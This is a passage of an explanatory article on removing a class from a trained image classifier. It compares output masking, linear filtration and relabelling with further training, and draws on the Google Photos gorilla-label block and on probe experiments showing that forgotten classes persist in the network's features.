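# Removing a class from a trained classifier: relabelling its examples versus editing the model

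## How a classifier works and where a class can be taken out

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. Its builders collect pictures that people have already labelled, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts the program's weights (often millions of numbers) until its labels mostly agree with the human ones. Sometimes the owner later wants to remove one label while keeping everything else working, a problem called class removal.

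The owner of a classifier can remove a class by blocking its label, or by giving its pictures other labels and training on those. Both methods are easy, but they mostly leave the network's internal encoding of the class intact. The owner can instead change the features and weights that the network uses to recognize the class. This requires finding those features and weights, and researchers disagree about how well anyone can do that.

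Suppose a classifier has three labels, cat, dog and wolf, and its owner wants to remove the wolf class. Wolf is the forget class, and cat and dog are the retain classes.

### Why people ask, and where the research began

Some owners want to stop an offensive error, the best-known case being Google Photos, which in 2015 tagged photographs of Black people as gorillas. Others face a legal request. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask for the deletion of their personal data, and Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer (2020), in *Machine Unlearning*, consider the case where one person owns all the training data of a class, as can happen in biometrics. (In a face recogniser, the class simply is the person.)

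Categories also fall out of use for more routine reasons, or come under restrictions. Peng, Gunamardi and colleagues (2026), in *OSR*, mention online shops, whose product categories merge, split and disappear, and the North American Industry Classification System, whose codes are revised every few years. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, add licensing issues and data errors discovered only after training. Sometimes the label is fine but the classifier assigns it for a bad reason, such as calling an animal a wolf because there is snow behind it.

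The field of machine unlearning dates from 2015, when Cao and Yang named it in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They wanted systems to be able to forget any chosen piece of data, not only whole classes, for privacy, security (attackers can plant bad examples in the training data of a malware detector) or usability. Deleting a record does not change a model that has already learned from it. For example, one of their lab members lent a laptop to a friend who searched for the quiz show "Jeopardy!", and news about the show kept arriving on the lab member's phone even after he had deleted the search record.

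The obvious remedy is to delete the data and train again from scratch. The resulting model, called the retrained reference, is still the usual standard for judging methods that need less computation. But retraining can be slow. Removing one planted example from Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, took over a day of retraining. Cao and Yang instead rewrote the learning algorithm so that it depends on the data only through a small number of sums. Removing an example then requires only subtracting its term from each sum and recomputing the model.

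That trick does not work for neural networks. Baumhauer and colleagues explain that it requires fixing in advance every quantity the algorithm will compute from the data, whereas gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, chooses each step based on the previous ones. Every training example can affect every weight, and there is no term to subtract. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) studied forgetting in deep networks in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, with a particular interest in forgetting all examples with a given label. Researchers now call this class unlearning.

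### From picture to probabilities

A standard neural-network classifier has two parts. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, write them in one line:

f(x) = W·φ(x) + b

Here x is the picture, as an array of pixel values. The feature extractor φ is all the layers of the network except the last, and it turns the picture into a list of numbers called features. The last layer, called the head, consists of a matrix W, with one row of weights per class, and a list b, with one constant per class. The head computes a score for each class, called a logit, by multiplying every feature by that class's weight for it, adding up the products and adding the class's constant.

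A toy version makes this concrete. Suppose the extractor yields only three features, for a long muzzle, for fur and for snow, and that for one wolf photograph they come out as 2, 1 and 1. With suitably invented weights, the head computes:

- cat: 0×2 + 1×1 + 0×1 + 0 = 1
- dog: 1×2 + 1×1 + 0×1 + 0 = 3
- wolf: 1×2 + 1×1 + 2×1 − 1 = 4

Real networks have hundreds or thousands of unnamed features, and a single neuron often responds to several apparently unrelated things.

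Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a last step, the softmax function, converts them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p(class j) = exp(logit j) / (sum of exp(logit k) over all classes k)

For logits of 1, 3 and 4, the exponentials are about 2.7, 20.1 and 54.6, which sum to 77.4. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.04 for cat, 0.26 for dog and 0.71 for wolf (they add to 1.01 because of rounding).

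Two properties of softmax matter for removal. First, only differences between logits affect the probabilities, as *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the open textbook Dive into Deep Learning, shows. Adding 100 to all three scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. Wolf's logit is one point higher than dog's here, so wolf is e¹, or about 2.7, times as probable. Second, the probabilities always sum to one over the labels on the list, with no built-in "none of these". If wolf is removed from the list, the classifier must still give a photograph of a wolf one of the remaining labels.

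### What the labels do in training

Training uses a measure of the classifier's error on each labelled picture. The usual measure, cross-entropy loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the picture's label. The photograph above is labelled "wolf", which the classifier gave a probability of about 0.71, so the loss is about 0.35. If the label were "dog", the same output would give a loss of about 1.35.

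Gradient descent then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the label, where the label is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. For the wolf photograph, that gives 0.04 for cat, 0.26 for dog and −0.29 for wolf. A training step goes against the slope, so it raises the wolf logit and lowers the other two. Changing the label to "dog" makes the slope 0.04, −0.74 and 0.71, so the step raises the dog logit and sharply lowers the wolf logit.

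This correction changes both the head and the feature extractor, which learn together and depend on each other. In the head, the row of weights for wolf moves towards the photograph's features, and the rows for cat and dog move away from them. The correction also passes back through W into the extractor, whose weights change so that the photograph's features lie closer to the wolf row and further from the others.

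So labels shape features, although nobody specifies the features. Alain and Bengio (2016) write in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* that the loss puts pressure on the last layer to make the classes linearly separable, meaning that flat boundaries can divide them. After enough training, wolf photographs sit together in one region of feature space, so removing the class takes more than deleting its name from the list of labels.

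### Representations and linear probes

The list φ(x) is the network's representation of the picture, though the word is also used more loosely for the corresponding list at any earlier layer. *Representation Learning*, a set of MIT course notes, warns against confusing the representation with the weights, which are fixed once training ends and are the same for every picture. The representation is what those weights produce for one particular picture. Two photographs of golden retrievers can differ in nearly every pixel and still have almost the same representation.

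A representation cannot contain more information about the picture than the pixels did, because each layer can only keep information or lose it. The layers instead make useful information easier to extract, and the review *Representation Learning* (2012) defines its subject as learning representations that do this. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion next to a hexadecimal printout of a picture file. The printout holds more information, but only the photograph would let a person recognise the danger in time to escape.

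Editing a network to remove its wolf class can change how easily later computations detect that a photograph shows a wolf, but the photograph's pixels still contain that information.

To measure this, researchers use a linear probe, which is a new head for an existing network. They freeze the network, run labelled pictures through it, and record each picture's representation. They then train a linear classifier on these representations and test it on pictures not used in training. If the probe identifies wolves accurately, the representation still separates wolves from cats and dogs, whatever the original head outputs. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers because a probe measures the network without altering it. The training problem is also convex, so the probe cannot get stuck in a poor solution when a better one exists.

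The probe's labels need not be the ones the network was trained on. Someone could probe a network for Persian cats even if its only training label for them was "cat". A probe with many features and few examples can fit noise, so it should be judged by its accuracy on new pictures. Even a successful probe shows only that a distinction is available in the representation, not that the classifier uses it.

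Golatkar and colleagues imagine a request to remove the digit 9 from a system that recognises handwritten digits. The system's owner complies by having it return nine scores instead of ten, so that it labels every 9 as some other digit. The system may still hold all its information about 9s and suppress it only in the output. Nobody could tell from the nine scores alone whether it does.

### Three different requests

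"Get rid of wolves" is the simplest request, because wolf is a class with its own label, training pictures, row in W and logit.

Suppose the owner wants to exclude Persian cats and keep all other cats. Persian cats are an unlabelled subclass of "cat", so they have no row or logit of their own, and blocking "cat" would block every cat. Zhu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning*, point out that most earlier work had assumed that the concept to be removed matches a label. They distinguish between the labels on the examples the owner hands over, the labels the model outputs, and the concept to be removed, which may differ from one another. Their illustrations come from CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small labelled pictures. If a model outputs only the broad label "people" and the request is to forget boys and girls, the concept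 is narrower than the label. The concept can also be broader than the labels, as when a model outputs "boy" and "girl" separately and the owner hands over pictures of both but wants it to forget people in general. Someone then has to find the rest of the unwanted examples in the unmarked data.

A request to remove a rule differs from a request to remove a class because the label stays. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, use "prediction rule" to mean the way a prediction depends on a concept in the input, such as predicting "car" because a road is present. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call such a rule a shortcut if it does well on standard tests but fails elsewhere. Their main example is a classifier that recognises cows on grass but not on a beach. Test pictures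 from the same source as the training pictures cannot reveal the problem, because the cows in them are also on grass.

"Snow means wolf" comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), in which a classifier was trained on 20 photographs hand-picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The toy weights above contain the same rule. If the wolf is on grass instead, the snow feature falls from 1 to 0 and the wolf logit drops from 4 to 2, which is below the dog logit of 3, so the classifier labels it a dog. A husky in snow with the same muzzle and fur would be labelled a wolf.

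Removing the rule should make the classifier label the wolf on grass as a wolf, whereas removing the class should stop it from labelling any picture as a wolf. But removing the rule can also remove the class by mistake. Setting the snow weight to zero in the toy head leaves the wolf logit one point below the dog logit for every possible picture. Snow was the only feature the head used to tell wolves from dogs, so the classifier needs a better one to keep the class.

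### The places to intervene

An owner can act at five places, three of them external to the model's computation and two internal.

| Place | What the owner does | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Leaves the network alone and blocks or redistributes the wolf score | External |
| Training labels | Gives the wolf photographs another label, such as "dog", and trains further | External |
| Training data | Deletes the wolf photographs, or adds new pictures, and trains again | External |
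| Weights | Changes selected numbers inside the network | Internal |
| Representation | Changes φ(x) so that wolves no longer stand apart in it | Internal |

The two methods differ in what the owner specifies. In relabelling, the owner chooses only the labels, and gradient descent determines how the weights change, including those of the feature extractor. Santurkar and colleagues call data collection a very indirect way of specifying what a model should do, and the same is true of relabelling. With an internal change, the owner targets the model's computation itself. If the change actually removes the class from that computation, the result is algorithmic exclusion.

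The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2023) makes a similar distinction between data reorganisation and model manipulation, and *Deep Unlearn* (2024), a benchmark of methods for image classifiers, uses the same two categories. The benchmark puts random relabelling under data reorganisation. It puts Saliency Unlearning under both, which makes sense because that method relabels the unwanted examples at random but then updates only the weights that matter most for them.

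The head is also hard to categorise. Deleting the wolf row from W edits the weights, but it has the same effect as discarding the wolf logit after the network has computed it. Baumhauer and colleagues use this equivalence by designing a linear filter for the outputs and then folding it into W, so that the owner can discard the original head. Here, such edits count as changes to the output, because the feature extractor still computes exactly what it did before, including for wolves.

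## Blocking a label at the output

The simplest way to remove the wolf class is to leave the classifier unchanged and block the wolf label at its output. The network still computes a logit for wolf, but a step added after the head replaces that logit with minus infinity. Since e^(−∞) is zero, softmax then gives wolf a probability of zero. Engineers call this masking the logit.

The toy wolf photograph had logits of 1 for cat, 3 for dog and 4 for wolf. With wolf masked, only the exponentials 2.7 and 20.1 remain, so dog gets 20.1/22.8, or 0.88, and cat gets 0.12. Dividing each old probability by the total that remains without wolf (renormalising) gives the same result:

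new p(dog) = p(dog) / (1 − p(wolf)) = 0.260 / 0.295 = 0.88

The original classifier gave this photograph of a wolf about a one in four chance of being a dog. With the wolf label masked, the probability of dog rises to 88%, although the photograph and the network are unchanged. Masking preserves the ratio of dog to cat (about 7.4 to 1) but discards the evidence that the animal is neither. Someone who sees only the output cannot distinguish this wolf from a real dog that scored 0.88.

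Masking guarantees that the forbidden label never appears and that every picture whose highest score belonged to another class keeps its label. The only cats and dogs that get a new label are those the classifier used to mistake for wolves, so accuracy on the retain classes cannot fall.

If blocking "wolf" makes the classifier label wolves as "dog", its owner can instead return no answer whenever wolf has the highest score. But anyone who notices when the blanks appear can then work out that a blank means wolf. It is easier for products that attach several tags to a picture, because they can drop the wolf tag and keep the rest.

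### Google Photos and the word "gorilla"

Google Photos is a product of that kind. In 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that the new app had filed photographs of him and a friend, both Black, under "gorillas". BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* reported that Google said it was "appalled". The Google executive Yonatan Zunger announced that the app would stop applying the label to groups of photos. According to PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas*, he also promised longer-term work on sensitive words and on recognising dark-skinned faces. ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015) quotes him as saying that the app had also labelled people of all races as dogs.

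More than two years later, WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) described a test of Google Photos with 40,000 images, many of animals. The app was good at finding pandas and poodles, but returned no results for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Searches for "baboon", "gibbon", "marmoset" and "orangutan" returned results, as did searches for capuchin and colobus monkeys that left out the word "monkey". WIRED also uploaded 20 photographs of chimpanzees and gorillas, and could find some of them under "forest", "jungle" or "zoo". A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had blocked "gorilla" from searches and tags after the 2015 incident and was also blocking the other three words.

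By 2023 the block covered more animals. *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (The New York Times, 2023) describes a test in which reporters searched a collection of 44 images. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, chimpanzees, monkeys, baboons or orangutans. Searches for baboons and orangutans had worked in WIRED's earlier test. A Google spokesman said the company had stopped the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

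Apple Photos had nearly the same gap, though it did find pictures in which the word "gorilla" was printed, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape. Both apps could find lemurs. Apple declined to comment. An iPhone user had already complained on Apple's support forum, in *Can't find monkeys in photos on my device* (2019), that searching for "monkey" returned nothing, while searching for "animals" returned the monkey photos along with those of other animals.

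Google Photos has since added Ask Photos, which uses Google's Gemini models, alongside the older keyword search. Digital Trends reported in July 2026 on a new button for switching between them. It is unclear whether either search finds gorillas today. ARY News' *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* describes users' complaints in 2026 that Ask Photos struggles to find a monkey at the zoo, but the search could simply be unreliable. The Museum of Failure's undated *Google PHOTOS* says the block is still in place "nearly a decade later" but does not describe a test.

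There is better evidence that Google Photos still blocks some search words. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reports that a user got no results for "weed", "cannabis" or "marijuana" in either kind of search, while "hemp" brought up the expected pictures. The report relies on one user's account, and Google had not commented when it appeared. If the account is right, the app can still find the pictures, and only certain search words fail.

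### What outsiders can infer about the model

Google has told reporters about the words its app blocks, but not what the model behind the app computes when it receives a photograph of a gorilla, so outsiders have had to guess.

The most suggestive evidence comes from Google Lens, a separate tool that searches the web from a photograph. When reporters from The New York Times showed it a dog, it suggested a breed. When they showed it a gorilla, it gave no label, but its "visual matches" were photographs of other gorillas. This suggests that gorilla photographs have similar representations in Lens. The New York Times took it as a sign that the technology recognises the animal, but matching similar pictures requires no gorilla category, and Lens may not share a model with Photos. The ape photographs that WIRED found under "forest" and "zoo" are weaker evidence, since trees or a fence could be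 enough to produce those tags.

Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher at Rice University, speculated to The New York Times that both companies might now be able to tell primates from people and were unwilling to risk another mistake. That seems plausible but is hard to check, because the block hides the model's correct answers along with its errors.

The original complaint, moreover, was about photographs of people. Two former Google employees told the newspaper that the training collection had contained too few photographs of Black people. Blocking a word does nothing about that. If a photograph of a person produces a high gorilla score, masking the score promotes the next label down, which could well be "chimpanzee" or "monkey". (This may be one reason why the list of blocked words grew, though Google has not said so.)

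The same kind of error can also recur in a product that lacks the block. According to a person who worked at Google at the time, the company's Nest home-security camera mistook some Black people for animals in internal testing years after 2015, and Google rushed to fix the error before users had access to the camera. Google says it has diversified its image datasets, which would address the cause, but users of Photos cannot see how well that worked while the labels stay blocked.

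### When the label itself is the problem

In February 2020 Google removed the labels "man" and "woman" from Cloud Vision, a service that labels images for other companies' software. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that the service would return a label such as "person" instead, because "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance".

Biometric Update's *Google responds to limitations of gender labels in facial analysis* describes a 2019 University of Colorado Boulder study that tested commercial facial analysis services on more than 2,000 Instagram pictures. The services correctly classified the gender of 98% of cisgender men and women, but misclassified trans men about 30% of the time and non-binary people every time.

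Better training data might have reduced some of those errors, but Google's stated objection also applies to correct labels. If appearance is not enough to tell a person's gender, a program that sees only the picture should not assign one. Removing the labels therefore fully answers the objection, regardless of what the network still encodes about faces and clothes. It also helps that "person" is accurate for everyone the service used to call a man or a woman, whereas "dog" is wrong for a wolf.

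### Sharing out the blocked probability

A classifier that must choose one label often has no such safe substitute, and the wolf's 0.71 must be divided among the remaining labels. Plain masking does this in proportion to their existing scores. If the owner wants outputs like those of the retrained reference, this split is a guess about how a classifier trained without wolves would score one.

Linear filtration, the method that Baumhauer and colleagues proposed in *Machine Unlearning*, was an early attempt to do better. The owner runs some pictures of each class through the model and records the class's average logits. For cats and dogs, the filter should keep these averages and drop only the wolf entry. For wolves, the owner chooses what the average cat and dog logits should be. A single matrix does all of this:

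F = B·A⁻¹

Each column of A is the current average for one class, and the corresponding column of B is the desired average. Replacing W with F·W builds the filter into the head.

Normalisation, the choice of B that Baumhauer and colleagues recommend, raises or lowers every entry in the wolf column by the same constant. A classifier tends to give low scores to every class except the right one, so a wolf photograph's remaining scores look suspiciously low once its wolf score is deleted. Suppose the toy photograph has the average logits of a wolf, and the cat and dog logits average 3 over the retain classes. Its remaining logits, 1 and 3, have a mean of 2, so normalisation shifts them to 2 and 4. Softmax depends only on the difference between them, which is still 2, so the classifier still gives dog a probability of 0.88.

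The same is true of every picture, because the filter adds an equal amount to each retained logit. Normalisation therefore produces exactly the same labels and probabilities as plain masking. This matches the experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, where normalisation changed no labels and left accuracy at 69.2%.

The benefit appears only to someone who can see the raw logits. To measure it, Baumhauer and colleagues trained 100 networks with the airplane class and 100 without, applied the filter to the first group, and trained attack programs to use the logits to tell the two groups apart. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one attack scored 0.61 on airplane pictures after the logit was simply deleted and 0.15 after normalisation. When they removed 4 of 40 people from a face recogniser, normalisation lowered the same attack's score only from 0.47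 to 0.38.

None of this changes the features, and the filter relies on them. Its formula adds the whole shift to an average wolf photograph and nothing to an average cat or dog, so the new head has to detect wolves in order to disguise them. Baumhauer and colleagues acknowledge the method's "shallowness" and call their goal weak unlearning, which requires only that the outputs match those of a retrained model. They point out that a dishonest owner could meet this definition by training a new model, answering every query with it, and keeping the old one in the same package.

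Masking and normalisation both assume that a retrained model would divide the missing probability proportionally. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, found that it does not. They retrained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 without the automobile class. The retrained network tended to call automobiles trucks, with a much stronger lean towards "truck" than proportional sharing predicts. Their remedy is to tilt the masked probabilities towards similar classes:

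new p(y) ∝ masked p(y) × exp(β·s)

Here s is the similarity between class y and the forget class, computed by comparing the two classes' rows in the head, and β sets the strength of the tilt. The sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled to sum to one. With β at 0, the formula gives plain masking. With invented similarities to wolf of 0.9 for dog and 0.1 for cat, and β at 2, the toy photograph's dog probability rises from 0.88 to 0.97. The tilt can therefore make a false answer more confident, which is appropriate when the goal is to imitate a retrained model but not when the owner wants fewer false labels.

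Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues train the network further, using the tilted probabilities as the target for forget-class pictures, rather than applying the formula as a filter. Their method is therefore related to relabelling. To check how closely the treated networks matched retrained ones, they trained a small classifier to recognise trucks from the truck logit alone and counted how many automobiles it accepted. It accepted about 90% for retrained networks, 47% for networks trained towards plain masked probabilities, and 82% for those trained with a β of 10. A β of 20 raised the share to 99%, overshooting the retrained networks, and cut accuracy on the retain classes from 94% to 78%. Even with a β of 10, a stronger attack could tell the treated networks from retrained ones 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

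The extra training updates the feature extractor, so the features change too. In a two-dimensional plot of them, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues show the automobile and truck clusters merging, as they do in the retrained network. The clusters would stay separate if the same formula were used only as an output filter. The merging is only weak evidence that the class is gone, because reducing hundreds of features to two dimensions can hide a difference that a linear probe would find.

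### When a block is enough

Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, told The New York Times that she had supported removing the gorilla label, "at least for a while". She argued that people seldom need to label a gorilla, while a wrong label perpetuates a harmful stereotype. Her argument is stronger for a service with many users. Google Photos had 500 million when WIRED tested it, so even a very rare error would happen to someone. Better training can make the error rarer, but blocking the word prevents it. Blocking is therefore a reasonable choice when the complaint is about the word itself and the owner can return something harmless instead, such as a broader label or no tag at all.

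A forced second choice can be worse than the original answer. For example, a mushroom identifier that masked "death cap" and renormalised would label some death caps as an edible species.

Blocking also works only if the owner controls every route to the model. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can remove the mask. If the owner has also deleted the wolf row from the head, that person can use some labelled photographs of wolves to train a new row on the unchanged features.

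A deletion request is even harder to satisfy this way. If someone asks to be removed from a face recogniser, blocking their label may keep their name out of its output, but the feature extractor's weights will still be partly the result of training on their photographs.

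## Relabelling the unwanted examples and training again

Anyone who holds the weights can remove a mask, so an owner may prefer to change the weights. The simplest way is relabelling, which means giving each wolf photograph another label and training the classifier further. The new label can be a random wrong class, the wrong class that is most similar according to the network, or an extra class such as "other". The owner doesn't need to know how the network recognises wolves.

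If the wolf photographs are dropped instead of relabelled, and the network is trained further on only the cats and dogs, it sees no more wolves, so nothing directly corrects its answer for them. When Gao and colleagues dropped one class of CIFAR-10 and trained for three more passes through the rest, the network still recognised 47.67% of the dropped class on average, with large differences between classes. Training with a large learning rate can overwrite more. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) did this with a different network in *Boundary Unlearning*, and accuracy on the dropped class fell from 99.92% to 0.22%.

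### One update, step by step

Training only on mislabelled wolves can damage the other classes. Ha, Park and Yoon (2025), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, gave random labels to ten of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, and accuracy on the other 90 collapsed from 75.76% to 17.94%. The usual remedy is to train on correctly labelled retain-class pictures at the same time. *Selective Forgetting of Deep Networks at a Finer Level than Samples* (2020) already combined a forgetting term with a protective one. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, write the random-label version as:

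L(θ) = average of ℓ(f(x), ỹ) over forget pictures + λ × average of ℓ(f(x), y) over retain pictures

Here θ stands for all the network's weights, ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, y is a picture's true label, and ỹ is a wrong label drawn at random. The number λ sets how strongly training protects the retain classes.

For each update, the training program takes a batch of relabelled wolves and a batch of correctly labelled cats and dogs. It computes the two average losses and the slope of their weighted sum with respect to every weight. It then moves each weight a small distance against its slope:

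new θ = θ − η × (slope of L)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

The toy wolf photograph, with features of 2 for muzzle, 1 for fur and 1 for snow, shows what the forget term does. With the new label "dog", the slopes for the cat, dog and wolf logits are 0.04, −0.74 and 0.71, as before. The slope for a weight in the head is the slope for its logit times the feature that the weight multiplies. With η at 0.2, wolf's muzzle weight therefore changes by −0.2 × 0.71 × 2, or −0.28. The same calculation for the other weights gives:

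| Row of the head | Muzzle | Fur | Snow | Constant | Logit for the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, before | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Dog, after | 1.30 | 1.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 4.04 |
| Wolf, before | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 4 |
| Wolf, after | 0.72 | 0.86 | 1.86 | −1.14 | 3.01 |

One step in the head is enough to turn the wolf into a "dog", although its features are still 2, 1 and 1.

In real training the correction also changes the feature extractor. This head separates wolf from dog by snow, so the slope for the snow feature starts at 1.41, and the extractor's weights shift towards giving this photograph a lower snow value. Enough of this shift could erase the distinction between the two animals, but the correction is proportional to the remaining error. After the head's single step, the slope for the snow feature is down to 0.43, and it keeps shrinking as the head learns the new label,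 so the features change little once the output is right.

### Choosing the false label

With random labels, about half of the wolves become "cat" and half "dog". Nothing in a photograph predicts which label it received, so unless the network memorises individual pictures, it minimises its loss by giving every wolf a 50% chance of each label. The retain term is lowest when the network is nearly certain that real dogs are dogs, so a network that fits both has to tell wolves from dogs.

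Chen and colleagues found that training on random labels left a network's outputs on the forget class much less certain than a retrained network's, which could help an attacker identify the pictures in that class. They also object that random labels shift the boundaries between the other classes at random.

Their alternative, Boundary Shrink, looks for the nearest wrong class. It alters each forget picture slightly, in the direction that raises the loss for its true label:

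x′ = x + ε × sign(slope of the loss with respect to x)

The original classifier labels the altered picture x′, and the new training uses that label for the unaltered picture x. For most wolves this would presumably be "dog". On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the forget class's training pictures was 5.94% after Boundary Shrink, compared with 10.40% after random labelling, and Boundary Shrink did slightly less damage to the retain classes. The owner can also choose a different label from the one the search finds. *Targeted Unlearning Using Perturbed Sign Gradient Methods With Applications On Medical Images* (2025) points out that the choice of label can steer the forgotten pictures towards a particular wrong class, which is useful when some mistakes are more harmful than others.

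Labelling a wolf "dog" is still false. In *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning*, He, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that relabelling replaces the network's knowledge with incorrect knowledge instead of removing it, and that the false labels conflict with the remaining data. The ideal labels would be the retrained reference's predictions, but an owner who had those would not need to relabel anything. As a substitute, they blend each forget picture, pixel by pixel, with a picture from a retain class and use the second picture's label. If a wolf is blended with a dog, the label "dog" is partly correct because the picture contains a dog.

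Their main evidence is that, with relabelling, accuracy on the forgotten pictures keeps falling until it is well below the retrained reference's. It comes from forgetting a random 1% of pictures, most of which a retrained network would still classify correctly. The evidence is weaker for forgetting a whole class, because a network retrained without wolves never predicts "wolf" anyway. The conflict with the remaining data is still a problem, since the wolves are now labelled "dog", the same as real dogs.

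### The trouble with "other"

A network that answers "other" for wolves and "dog" for dogs has to tell the two apart, which is the ability the owner wanted to remove. The label itself seems accurate, because a wolf is neither a cat nor a dog.

In the toy head, the owner could add a fourth row for "other", copy wolf's old weights into it, and switch the wolf row off. The result would be the old classifier with one name changed. It would fit the new labels as well as the old classifier fitted the old ones, so nothing in training favours a different solution. Adding foxes, sofas and street scenes to "other" would help only a little, because the network would still have to separate wolves from dogs, though no longer from foxes.

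Labelling every wolf "dog" avoids this problem in principle, because a network that treated wolves exactly like dogs would fit those labels perfectly. But the network can also keep wolves and dogs in separate clusters on the same side of the decision boundary without increasing the loss.

Chen and colleagues' Boundary Expanding method adds an output neuron for an extra class, trains the pictures to be forgotten towards it, and then deletes it. Ha and colleagues later tested how easily five pictures could bring a forgotten class back. They averaged the five pictures' features and mixed the result into the head as a new row for the class, allowing accuracy on the retained classes to fall by at most one point. On CIFAR-10, this recovered 99.98% of the class after Boundary Expanding, 72.96% after Boundary Shrink and 64.08% after random labels, compared with 58.70% for a retrained network.

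These results fit the argument against "other" but do not prove it. The original network scored 100% on the same test, so the extra class preserved the distinction but may not have strengthened it. Boundary Expanding also trains only on the forget pictures, so its training never contrasts "other" with the retain classes. Boundary Shrink, whose labels come closest to allowing a merger, left more of the class recoverable than random labels did.

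The label "other" is a poor choice for making the network stop recognising wolves, but it suits an owner who only wants truthful outputs, since it is the only one of these labels that is correct for a wolf.

### What remains after random relabelling

Gao and colleagues tested random relabelling on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They gave each example in one class a random label from the other nine, then trained for three more passes. They repeated this for each of the ten classes. On average, accuracy on the forget class fell from 93.98% to 0, while accuracy on the retain classes fell only from 93.98% to 92.93%.

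Judging by its outputs, the network had forgotten the class almost completely. But a linear probe trained on all ten classes still correctly classified 92.49% of the forget class's examples, compared with 94.02% for a probe on the original network. When the forget class was airplanes, output accuracy dropped to nearly zero within the first few updates, while probe accuracy barely changed throughout. This is what we would expect from the toy update.

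Gao and colleagues also froze the feature extractor and trained only the head, so the features stayed identical to the original network's. Random relabelling again reduced forget accuracy to 0, and retained accuracy was slightly higher than before, at 93.39%. Dropping the examples also reduced forget accuracy to 0, compared with 47.67% when the whole network was trained.

Zero accuracy on the forget class is very weak evidence of removal. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) proves that deleting a class's output leaves every probe of the hidden layers unchanged. Yet simply masking the output scores slightly better than random relabelling on the usual output measures, because it doesn't reduce accuracy on the retained classes.

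Gao and colleagues put several other unlearning methods through the same tests. Saliency Unlearning (SalUn) also uses random labels but updates only selected weights. SCRUB trains a copy of the network to agree with the original on retain pictures and disagree with it on forget pictures. NegGrad+ uses no false labels. It raises the loss for the forget pictures' true label while lowering the loss on the retain pictures. For one forgotten CIFAR-10 class, the averages were:

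| Method | Retained accuracy | Forget accuracy | Probe accuracy on forget class | Retained accuracy, head-only training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 93.98% | 93.98% | 94.02% | – |
| Random labels | 92.93% | 0% | 92.49% | 93.39% |
| SalUn | 93.19% | 0% | 92.57% | 93.38% |
| SCRUB | 91.37% | 0% | 74.79% | 93.12% |
| NegGrad+ | 92.85% | 0% | 67.09% | 93.08% |

Head-only training also brought forget accuracy to 0 for all four methods. The probe results are less uniform. The two relabelling methods left the class almost as easy to recognise as before, while SCRUB and NegGrad+ weakened it noticeably. (Even a retrained network, which has never seen the class, allows a probe 77.35%.)

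One possible reason is that the correction from a false label fades as the network learns that label, whereas NegGrad+'s correction to the forget class's logit grows towards its maximum as the class's probability approaches zero, so NegGrad+ pushes the features to change for longer. Gao and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the differences between methods are smaller on some of their harder datasets. When they removed 20 of the 200 classes in Tiny-ImageNet, a larger collection of small pictures, probe accuracy fell from 66.08% to 57.82% with random labels and to 54.68% with NegGrad+.

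In other experiments, much of the class also survived relabelling, but the amount varied. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports 0% output accuracy for Amnesiac, a relabelling method, on the same kind of network and data. A probe still recognised 74.68% of the forget class, down from 98.2% in the original network, so relabelling can do some damage to the internal encoding. Habbati and colleagues found almost no damage. Output accuracy was also 0%, but a probe still recognised about 98% of the class.

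Habbati and colleagues describe their substitute labels as random, but they probably were not. After training on CIFAR-10, the model classified most forgotten airplanes as "automobile", most automobiles as "bird" and most birds as "cat". On CIFAR-100, it classified most clouds as "cockroach" and most pears as "pickup truck". Each of these is the next label on the dataset's list. Habbati and colleagues attribute the pattern to the geometry of the features, but it is hard to see why clouds would resemble cockroaches. It seems more likely that their code gave every picture in a class the same substitute label. If so, their experiment tests the kind of relabelling that could merge a forgotten class with its substitute, and the classes did not merge.

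### How the label disappears while the class remains

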